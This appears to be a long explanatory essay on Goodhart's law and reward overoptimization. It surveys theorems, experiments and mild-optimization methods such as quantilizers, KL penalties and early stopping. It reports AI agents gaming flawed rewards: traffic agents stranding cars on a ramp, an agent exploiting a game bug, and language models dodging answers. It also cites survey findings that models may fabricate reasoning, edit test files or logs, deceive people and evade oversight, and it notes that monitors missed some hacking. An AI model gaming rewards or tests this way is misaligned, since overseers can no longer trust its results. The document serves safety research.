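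*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines two kinds of dependence and defines four outcomes. Its definition of "strong" is stricter than the earlier one because it requires true value to fall to its minimum.

| Outcome | What strong optimization does to true value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Maximizes it, and the proxy stays informative | Power-law true value, error with a lighter tail |
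| Benign | Maximizes it, although the proxy becomes almost uninformative among the top options | Normal true value, normal error |
| Weak | Leaves it below some level short of the maximum | Normal true value, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Drives it to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are larger for options with low true value |

When true value and error are both normal, dependence changes how fast true value rises but not whether it rises. Let a be the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among options that score above a high threshold m, expected true value is approximately

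**m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)**

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the value of one half from the earlier example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume a is greater than b, which keeps a + c positive. If a + c were negative, true value would fall as m rose. But the proxy would then be negatively correlated with true value from the start, so nobody would have chosen it.

In the heavy-tailed example, options with low true value tend to have large errors, so selection drives true value towards zero, its minimum. True value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a heavier tail is not always more dangerous. Multiplying the threshold by 10 can divide true value by 100 with one tail and by 1,000 with a lighter one. This happens because, with a lighter tail, an option's true value must be extremely close to zero for its error to be large enough to reach the threshold.

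Even reducing a proxy's errors can make the outcome worse. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a case where true value is standard normal and the errors are normal with a wider spread. If the errors are independent of true value, the true value of the selected option rises without limit as selection gets stronger. If someone then makes the proxy exactly right for every option with a true value below −1 or above 1, the highest scores go to mediocre options, because only they still have errors. Stronger selection can then no longer raise the selected option's true value above 1.

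El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that algorithms create such problems when they change their own environment. They simulate a recommender system whose user's tastes drift towards what it has already shown. The measure used to choose between versions of the system gives the user's original taste ten times too much weight, so it underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true value. The best version had a true value of 56,539, while the version that scored highest on the measure had 986, less than 2% as much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

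*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further and argues that the strong case is plausibly the default, because errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. It also argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems support this second claim well, since the breaking point depends on the tails, which ordinary testing reveals little about. They support the first claim less well, because harm below the starting point also requires a particular kind of error, one that favours bad options, and nobody has shown that such errors are more common than harmless ones.

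### Taking resources from whatever the objective leaves out

One reason to expect errors that favour bad options is that goals compete for resources. Cutting something the proxy doesn't measure can free resources for what it does measure, which raises the proxy but can lower true value, as happened in the department that counted papers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build their model on this competition.

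In their model, the state of the world is a list of numerical attributes. True value rises whenever any attribute rises. Raising any attribute uses resources, so a feasibility constraint limits the total, and each attribute also has a lower limit. The proxy rises with the attributes it includes, but it leaves out at least one. A robot moves through feasible states until its proxy score approaches the highest attainable.

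Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

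Suppose the platform starts out with high diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the robot always keeps the two attributes in each pair equal:

| Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

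At first the robot raises true value, because ad revenue and engagement are so low that it can increase them with little loss in the other attributes. It keeps optimizing after true value peaks, and true value then falls faster and faster. The final 1% increase in the proxy, from 14 to 14.14, lowers true value by 12%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern of gains followed by losses whichever two attributes the designers put into the proxy.

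According to their Theorem 1, if the robot settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower limit there. The proof is that if diversity were still above its lower limit, the robot could raise its score by reducing diversity slightly and spending the freed resources on ad revenue, so it wouldn't have settled yet. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that has to hold the omitted attributes constant.

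Neth notes that the proof never uses the assumption that true value rises with every attribute. The theorem therefore also applies when people care only about x and use y as a proxy because the two have usually been correlated. If x and y compete for resources, maximizing y drives x to its minimum. This explains why a correlation that held in ordinary conditions can disappear under strong optimization.

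Theorem 1 leaves open whether the final state is bad, since the omitted attributes might matter very little. Theorem 2 deals with how bad it can get, using a condition called *compactness*. For any level of true value u, the condition applies to the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u, ignoring the attributes' lower limits. This set is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The second requirement means that if you go far enough in any direction, you reach a state that either violates the resource constraint or is worth less than u.

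Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The set is compact for every u.
- For every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute it omits, optimizing the proxy eventually takes true value to u or below, provided the omitted attribute's lower limit is low enough.

The first condition implies the second because a compact set always contains a state with the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can reduce an omitted attribute a little further if the attribute's lower limit is low enough. The freed resources can then raise the proxy score above that of every state worth at least u. A robot that approaches the highest attainable score must therefore leave the set, however it searches.

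Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy compactness. If extra resources spent on an attribute eventually add almost nothing, then under some further technical conditions, endlessly trading one attribute for another must eventually lower true value. Neth gives an example in which the trade never lowers it. True value is x + 2y, x and y together can't exceed 5, and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y adds 1 to true value, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true value.

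### How far things can fall

Neth has two objections to using Theorem 2 to explain harm. One is that true value gets arbitrarily bad only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose people care equally about happiness (x) and beauty (y), so true value is x + y. Suppose also that neither can go below zero and that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true value ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if we start from x = y = 3, where true value is 6, but a small gain if we start from x = y = 2, where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one is a loss and the other a gain.

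The recommendation example has the same limitation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it meets the conditions of Theorem 2. But a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. If the attributes stop at zero, true value stops at 14.14, so a platform that started at 12 would end up better off.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any true value with a floor. If things can never be worse than some level u, then every state within the resource limit is worth at least u. When the lower limits are ignored, these states stretch to infinity, so the set isn't compact. Yet a floor doesn't prevent harm. In the happiness and beauty example, true value can be squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than which. Compactness no longer holds, but maximizing happiness still leads to the same state, which people starting from x = y = 3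 still regard as worse than where they began.

He proposes two replacements, each of which gives a result when combined with Theorem 1:

- **Minimal Balance:** In every feasible state that maximizes true value, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. It follows that maximizing the proxy doesn't achieve the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** In the current state, some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum, and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the current one. It follows that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

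The argument against relying on interim values needs a condition like Actual Balance, because an outcome can fall short of the best possible one and still be a large improvement. On the recommendation platform, the best feasible state with no diversity is worth 17.3, so a platform that starts at 18.8 satisfies Actual Balance and is bound to lose value. Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A platform that starts at 16 doesn't satisfy it but still falls to 14.14, because the proxy leaves out well-being as well as diversity.

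Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. But Actual Balance is a claim about how good the feasible alternatives are, and a capable system might change what is feasible. If the platform's resource limit rose from 100 to 400, the robot could end with 14.14 each of ad revenue and engagement. Even without any diversity or well-being, that state would be worth 28.3, more than the best state under the old limit. Growth can't make up for the loss if the attributes multiply, as in the √(ab) example, because losing one completely would reduce the total value to zero.

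The resource model also leaves out attributes that support each other. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that every increase in an attribute uses up resources in this model, so no improvement can return the resources it uses. On a real platform, unhappy users may leave, so a system that maximizes revenue has some reason to protect their well-being, but only up to the point where more well-being stops adding revenue. That point may be well below what people want.

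### No deadline for the harm

Theorem 1 describes where optimization ends, and Theorem 2 describes what happens eventually, but as Neth stresses, neither gives a rate. Both theorems would apply equally to a robot that followed the path in the recommendation table in an afternoon and to one that took a century.

Only the fast robot supports premise 3. But if the designers review the slow robot after a year and find that true value has risen from 16 to 18.8, that isn't strong evidence that it's safe, because both robots improve things before they do any harm.

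Neth points out that even under Actual Balance, true value can fall as soon as optimization begins. If the platform started at its best state, with 5 of everything, any increase in the proxy would make it worse. The better the starting point, the less time people have before a wrong objective begins to harm them.

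## What experiments on overoptimization found

The theorems show that true value can fall as optimization gets stronger, but not how often this happens in the systems people train. Finding out requires measuring true value at every stage of optimization. If the true value is human judgement, this takes a very large number of ratings, so experimenters usually replace the human raters with something cheaper.

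### A model in place of human raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model, as the measure of true value. In each pair of answers from a language model, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these labeled pairs to train proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

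One method was best-of-n selection, which chooses the answer with the highest proxy score from n answers. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The experimenters measured optimization pressure by the KL divergence from the starting model. To calculate it, take the answers that the optimized system gives and work out how many times more likely each has become. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of these ratios. A divergence of 3 means that a typical answer has become about 20 times more likely. Best-of-n selection has a simple formula:

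**KL = log n − (n − 1)/n**

Picking from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and picking from 60,000 gives about 10. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting model. These curves fitted the results:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

For both curves, α describes the early gains and β describes how strongly further optimization works against them. The experimenters chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is probably inaccurate very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

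### Where true value peaks

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

**d = α/(2β)**

The gain there is α²/(4β). Because the curve is symmetric around its peak, the whole gain disappears at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
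| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 147 answers, but losing all of it takes 24 million, because d grows very slowly with n.

Reinforcement learning can lose its gain much faster. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears when d is about 2.7 times that value. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If both patterns hold, a training run that peaks after 1,000 steps will have lost its entire gain by about step 2,700. Premise 3 depends on this kind of speed, which differs enormously between the two methods even when they use the same flawed proxy.

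In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies, because β shrank as the proxies got larger while α stayed about the same. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

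Using a more capable language model didn't make overoptimization worse. Gao and his co-authors compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the KL divergence at which its gold score peaked and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were both almost the same as for the smaller one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison does show that a system's capability is distinct from the optimization pressure applied to it.

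Independent, normally distributed errors can't fully explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

### How much optimization the data can support

These experiments did not yield a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one from a simple model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In the model, each answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The preference data consists of comparisons between M pairs of answers, and each answer is relevant to a new question with probability p.

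Two things limit the gain over the starting model. One is the KL divergence, K, since a system that stays close to the starting model can't favour good answers very much. The other is ignorance. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only about 2pM of those are relevant to a given question. The system has no information about the rest, so at best it can pick the best of the relevant ones it knows about. The highest of m normal draws is, on average, at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Together these give:

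**gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})**

If one answer in a hundred is relevant, the gain from 3,000 comparisons can't exceed 2.9 standard deviations, however hard the system searches. Using 300,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many, raises that limit by less than half, to 4.2.

The formula also suggests how many answers to search. In best-of-n selection, K is roughly log n, so the useful number of answers grows in proportion to M, the amount of feedback. Searching more answers than that doesn't raise the limit, and it may lower the actual gain if the proxy is imperfect.

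Aouad and his co-authors tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The peak gain was close to linear in √log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy (1 would be a perfect fit). For that proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

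The pattern persisted when the experimenters added enough noise to reverse about a third of the preferences. They also found it with a second method that reweights answers to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning, although they didn't train a language model that way. The result is discouraging in one respect for the argument against interim values, because learning more about what people want makes stronger optimization useful, but the benefits grow very slowly.

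### More capable agents

Searching through more answers increases optimization pressure without changing the underlying system. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the system instead. They wrote nine flawed objectives for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each objective and scored the results by a separate true reward. They call exploiting gaps in a flawed objective *reward hacking*.

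In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward favours short commutes, but the flawed objective rewards high average speed. Small agents let their cars merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stop their cars on the ramp. The far more numerous cars on the highway no longer have to slow down, so average speed rises. But the average commute gets much longer, because the passengers on the ramp are stuck.

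Larger agents earned less true reward on five of the nine objectives. On four of those, true reward dropped abruptly when the agents passed a certain size and their behaviour shifted to a different strategy. Extrapolating from smaller agents would have given little warning of these drops.

| Kind of error | Objectives tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
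| Different goals standing in for the right ones | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, applied to too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This fits the town example, where a wrong weight did little harm and a missing good did a lot. But nine hand-picked objectives are too few to establish a rule, and model size isn't the only source of optimization pressure. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on one of the wrongly weighted objectives, in the Atari game, true reward rose at first and then fell, even though that objective looks harmless in this table.

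Most of the flawed objectives correlated positively with true reward, even in the behaviour of agents that were exploiting them, so a monitor that checked only for this correlation would have missed the problem. The experimenters also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%.

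Another Atari objective had the opposite result. It rewarded the agent for keeping its plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, which raised both rewards because the plane scored points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay safe indefinitely.

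### Imperfect judges of computer programs

Success is easier to measure with programs than with human ratings, because anyone can run a program. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used this to compare a perfect checker with learned ones. Each task had a hidden four-step program built from simple operations such as doubling or squaring a number. A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight test cases on which its output matched the hidden program's. The learned checkers never ran the programs. They estimated the reward from which operations a program contained and which pairs of operations appeared together, after training on 1,000 random examples for each task.

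With no selection, the average candidate scored 0.079. Picking the best of 2,048 candidates with the perfect checker raised the score to 0.831. With the learned checker, true reward peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, even though the checker's own estimate kept rising. This is clear overoptimization. The extra search lost the earlier gains, but the final score was still slightly above the average for a random pick.

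Reddy M and Karmakar then repeated the experiment with about 10 billion possible programs, after writing down which results would count against them. They predicted that true reward would collapse again, but it did not.

| Possible programs | Learned checker | True reward as the search grew | Share of the perfect checker's score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 46,000 | Simple | Peaked near n = 512, then fell to 0.104 at 2,048 | 13% |
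| About 10 billion | Simple | Levelled off: 0.191 at n = 256, 0.184 at 4,096 | 32% |
| About 10 billion | Stronger | Kept rising, to 0.357 at n = 4,096 | 59% |

The gap between the learned and perfect checkers widened in every row, as premise 2 requires, but true reward clearly fell in only one. The small drop in the second row could easily be chance. More optimization improved results with the stronger checker over this range, though that checker might still fail in a larger search.

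Current language models showed a milder version of the same pattern when they acted as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to Python problems, and two models scored them without running the code. With Haiku as the judge, the chosen solution earned 84% of the best available score when the judge chose from two solutions, and 73% when it chose from 32. With the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the share fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. These figures only compare the chosen solution with the best one available, so they don't show that the chosen solutions got worse.

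Large errors appeared even when the model writing the solutions wasn't trying to fool the judges. Among 32 ordinary attempts at a problem, the solution that Haiku overrated most had a score about 0.53 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the largest error among the attempts, not the typical error in the solution the judge picked, but a strong enough search can find such errors.

### Training language models on flawed rewards

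Reinforcement learning produced a much larger fall in the real score than selection did. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python, rewarding it with scores from a learned checker that did not change during training. Over 400 steps, the checker's score rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The real score, measured by running the programs, peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the model settled on fragments about 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

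The flawed reward may not explain all of that drop. In a comparison run that used the real test results as its reward, the score also ended well below its peak, at 0.460 compared with 0.687. Training was evidently unstable, or the peaks were partly luck. But the run with the flawed reward ended much lower, at 0.063, so the difference in reward probably mattered a great deal. Each figure comes from a single run, so nobody yet knows how much the scores would vary if the runs were repeated.

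Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on legal questions with yes-or-no answers. Their reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, not on whether the answer was right. After training, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, as the share of responses that included an answer fell from 90% to 11%. Responses nearly doubled in length, and many hit the 256-token limit before the final line, where the answer belonged.

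Training may therefore not have reduced the model's knowledge of law. When the trained model answered, it was right about 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but only about 35 responses contained an answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether it learned to avoid answering or just reached the length limit first. A higher limit would help to settle this. A reward that ignores correctness is badly wrong from the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of slightly wrong values.

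In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of exploitation. A model may exaggerate surface features, such as length or politeness. It may produce convincing but fabricated reasoning, since many checkers look only at the final answer. It may learn the weaknesses of the particular judge that scores it. An agent that can act on a computer may also change the test files or logs, if it has access to them, instead of doing the task.

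Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to get worse as models become more capable. They also report evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive people or evade oversight in other tasks. If so, a small error in one narrow objective could cause problems in very different tasks.

The experiments with two sizes of language model and with the Atari plane are exceptions to that expectation, but they don't refute it. An ability such as editing the tests could make exploitation jump, much as the traffic agents switched strategies once they were large enough. But a more capable judge can help, as the comparison between Haiku and Sonnet suggests. Whether the problem grows may depend on whether the system being optimized improves faster than the judge.

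### What the experiments count as true value

The gold model in the 2022 experiments scored some answers oddly. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy rated "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The pothole answer was the best of the three by the experiment's standard, although most people would prefer the sponge.

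Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. Their measurements could therefore understate the damage. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, optimizing the proxy exploits that mistake without lowering the gold score.

In the diabetes task, whether there was any damage depends on the choice of true reward. The flawed objective was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger agents reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, but a richer patient might consider the same result an improvement.

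Similarly, legal accuracy fell from 50% to 7% on a measure that gives a missing answer no more credit than a wrong one. Sahoo and Shenk also used a score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On that scale, the same responses fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the model originally gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A client who would act on bad legal advice might lose little, or even benefit, if the model gave no answer.

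Running a program avoids these disputes only because the experimenters have already decided what counts as success. The studies show how a proxy can depart from a standard set in advance. None of them compares what people want now with what they would endorse after adequate reflection. An interim value can also be wrong because the standard itself is wrong, and then no gold model or test suite exists to reveal the error.

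The damage also stayed inside the experiments. The stranded commuters were simulated, and researchers could replace a trained model with the saved copy of the original. The studies are useful evidence for premise 2 and, where they measure how quickly true value falls, for part of premise 3. They provide no evidence for premise 4, because restarting the experiment undoes everything the system did.

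## Mild optimization

In many of these experiments, true value rose before it fell. A system that had stopped at the peak would have kept the gains and avoided the losses. This suggests a reply to the argument against relying on interim values. If the harm comes from optimizing a flawed objective too hard, then mild optimization, which means optimizing it less, could reduce the harm without better values or faster reviews.

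### Four rules for holding back

| Method | Rule | What the designer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Accept any option that scores at least t | The threshold t |
| Quantilizing | Rank the actions a reference policy might take by proxy score, and pick at random from the top fraction q | The reference policy and q |
| Distance penalty | Maximize the proxy score minus β times the distance from a reference policy | The reference policy, the measure of distance and β |
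| Early stopping | Raise the proxy score step by step, and stop before the maximum | When to stop |

Satisficing is the simplest rule, but it doesn't specify which acceptable plan to choose. If a department needs twelve papers a year, a plan that produces sixty is as acceptable as one that produces twelve. A system that tries familiar plans first and stops at the first acceptable one will behave moderately. But a system that finds the highest-scoring plan and then checks it against the threshold is also satisficing.

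Kwa and colleagues note that selection above a threshold could model a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options. If the threshold is high enough, heavy-tailed errors can wipe out the satisficer's gains, as they do under other strong selection. A satisficer is therefore mild only if ordinary options can reach its threshold.

### The quantilizer guarantee

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) avoid this problem by restricting where the options come from. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her result, suggests drawing them from a reference policy that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them.

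One of MIRI's examples is a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 100 plans, and only the most profitable one causes a crash. The trader picks that plan 1% of the time, and a maximizer always picks it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten most profitable plans, so it causes a crash 10% of the time.

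The general guarantee follows in two steps. Let D(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the reference policy's behaviour and scales up those probabilities until they add up to 1. No probability grows by a factor of more than 1/q:

**Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q**

Now let C(a) be the cost of action a that the proxy leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

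**Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)C(a)**

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the reference policy's. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the reference policy. The derivation doesn't rely on the proxy being accurate, so the bound holds however wrong the proxy is.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when this guarantee is the best available. If designers know only the reference policy's average hidden cost, then among strategies whose largest increase in any action's probability is a factor of exactly 1/q, none has a better worst case than the quantilizer. A strategy that takes any action the reference policy never takes has no guarantee, because that action's hidden cost is unknown.

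The quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative, which means that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make things worse. Suppose instead that an action can have hidden benefits worth up to 10, and that the reference policy's hidden effects average −1. Large benefits could offset large harms in that average, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful actions. With q = 0.1, the worst-case hidden loss is then 100 instead of 10. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, Carey finds that only pure imitation of the reference policy still has a guarantee.

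Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, where they learned by imitating the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In one task, a one-legged robot earned true reward for staying up and moving forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. A system trained to maximize the proxy leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks.

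Quantilizers did less well against a system that imitated all the demonstrations. In the robot task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, and quantilizers with a larger q were about as good as the imitator. In the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball, quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator, so ignoring the proxy would have been better. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

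### The guarantee over a correction cycle

Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster once in 1,000,000 decisions, and q = 0.01. The quantilizer then causes at most one disaster in 10,000 decisions on average. If it makes 10,000 decisions between reviews, the bound on the expected number of disasters reaches 1, and the guarantee is no longer useful. In general, for a disaster rate p and N decisions between reviews, the bound is N × p/q.

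| q | Decisions until the bound reaches 0.01 | Decisions until the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |

The actual number of disasters may be far below the bound, because the quantilizer reaches it only if every disastrous action is among the top-scoring ones. But a proxy that doesn't account for disasters may well give disastrous actions top scores, as the profit score did with the stock market crash.

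The table also shows that the reference policy can be unsafe even without optimization. People may tolerate one disaster in a million human decisions because humans decide slowly. A system that imitates them perfectly but works a thousand times faster will cause disasters a thousand times as often. The disaster rate per decision is also hard to measure, since being 95% confident that it is below one in a million requires observing about three million decisions without a disaster.

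So far, each disaster has come from a single decision. Suppose one instead requires five unusual steps in a row. A person who takes each step 1% of the time would complete all five about once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately can raise the probability of every step to 100%, so it might cause the disaster every time. This compounding shows how repetition can weaken the guarantee. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

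Designers could have the system quantilize over plans for the whole cycle. The five-step disaster would then have a probability of at most one in 100 million. But this would give up most of the benefit of optimizing. If the proxy scores of 10,000 decisions vary independently and follow a normal distribution, choosing from the top 1% at every decision raises the total score by about 26,700 times the standard deviation of a single decision's score. Choosing once from the top 1% of whole plans raises it by about 267 times that standard deviation.

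### Limited pressure on a poor proxy

A distance penalty discourages departures from the reference policy without forbidding them. Developers of language models often measure this distance as the KL divergence from the model they started with. Marklund and colleagues study a version where the system maximizes λ times its expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence, with λ representing the optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the system keeps its starting policy. When λ is positive, the system multiplies each option's starting probability by e raised to the power of λ times the option's proxy score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

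Their earlier theorem implied that an objective might need an enormous amount of information to be safe for a very capable system. Their "Goldilocks" theorem shows that even a poor proxy can be useful under light optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, gives a better expected result than the contemporary value, which is the best result of uninformed behaviour. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies would turn out better than others.

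To prove it, Marklund and colleagues shrink the true reward until it carries very little information, then add random noise. They calculate how expected true value changes as λ begins to rise from zero, and find that it increases at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true value. Since those policies do differ, a small enough amount of pressure must increase it.

But the theorem doesn't show where optimization pressure stops helping, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. It also proves only that *some* poor proxy works. The proof uses a proxy with purely random errors, whereas a designer's actual proxy may favour bad options.

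The right λ can be hard to find. Suppose, for example, that a system chooses among a good policy (true value 1, proxy score 1), a useless one (true value 0, proxy score 0) and a harmful one (true value −10, proxy score 2). At first it chooses the good and useless policies equally often, and the harmful one very rarely.

| Pressure (λ) | True value if the harmful policy starts at 1 in 1,000 | True value if it starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
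|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −0.08 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −3.91 | 0.99 |
| 10 | −9.76 | 0.54 |
| 12 | −9.97 | −1.70 |

The best λ is about 1.8 in the first case and 5.4 in the second, so a λ of 6 is almost ideal in the second case but disastrous in the first. A designer who watched 100 runs of the starting policy would probably never see the harmful policy in either case, so they couldn't tell which λ to use.

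### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping also requires knowing where the limit lies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) presents a geometric explanation of why true reward can start to fall, and a stopping algorithm based on it.

They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If each action in each situation has a fixed reward, a policy's total reward is the sum of these rewards weighted by how often they occur. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies further along it earn more of that reward.

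The proxy and the true reward point in different directions. A system that always takes the steepest available route towards a higher proxy score moves in straight segments along the boundary of the solid. Each time it reaches another face, it has to turn further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy score rises more slowly. After enough turns, the system may be moving away from the true reward while the proxy score is still rising.

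This leads to a safe stopping rule if the designer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is. Suppose the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most 40°. A segment at an angle of φ to the proxy's direction is then at an angle of at most φ + 40° to the true reward's, so true reward is certain to rise as long as φ is below 50°.

| Segment | Angle with the proxy's direction | Proxy gain per unit of distance | Worst-case gain in true reward |
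|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 70° | 0.34 | −0.34 |

A cautious designer would stop before the third segment, although the proxy score is still rising. The designer can apply this rule before anyone notices harm, but it relies on the 40° limit, which may be hard to justify when the proxy leaves out things nobody has thought of. The rule can also stop optimization too soon. If the true reward lies 40° to the other side of the proxy, the third segment would increase it by 0.87 per unit of distance.

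### Small distances that hide large changes

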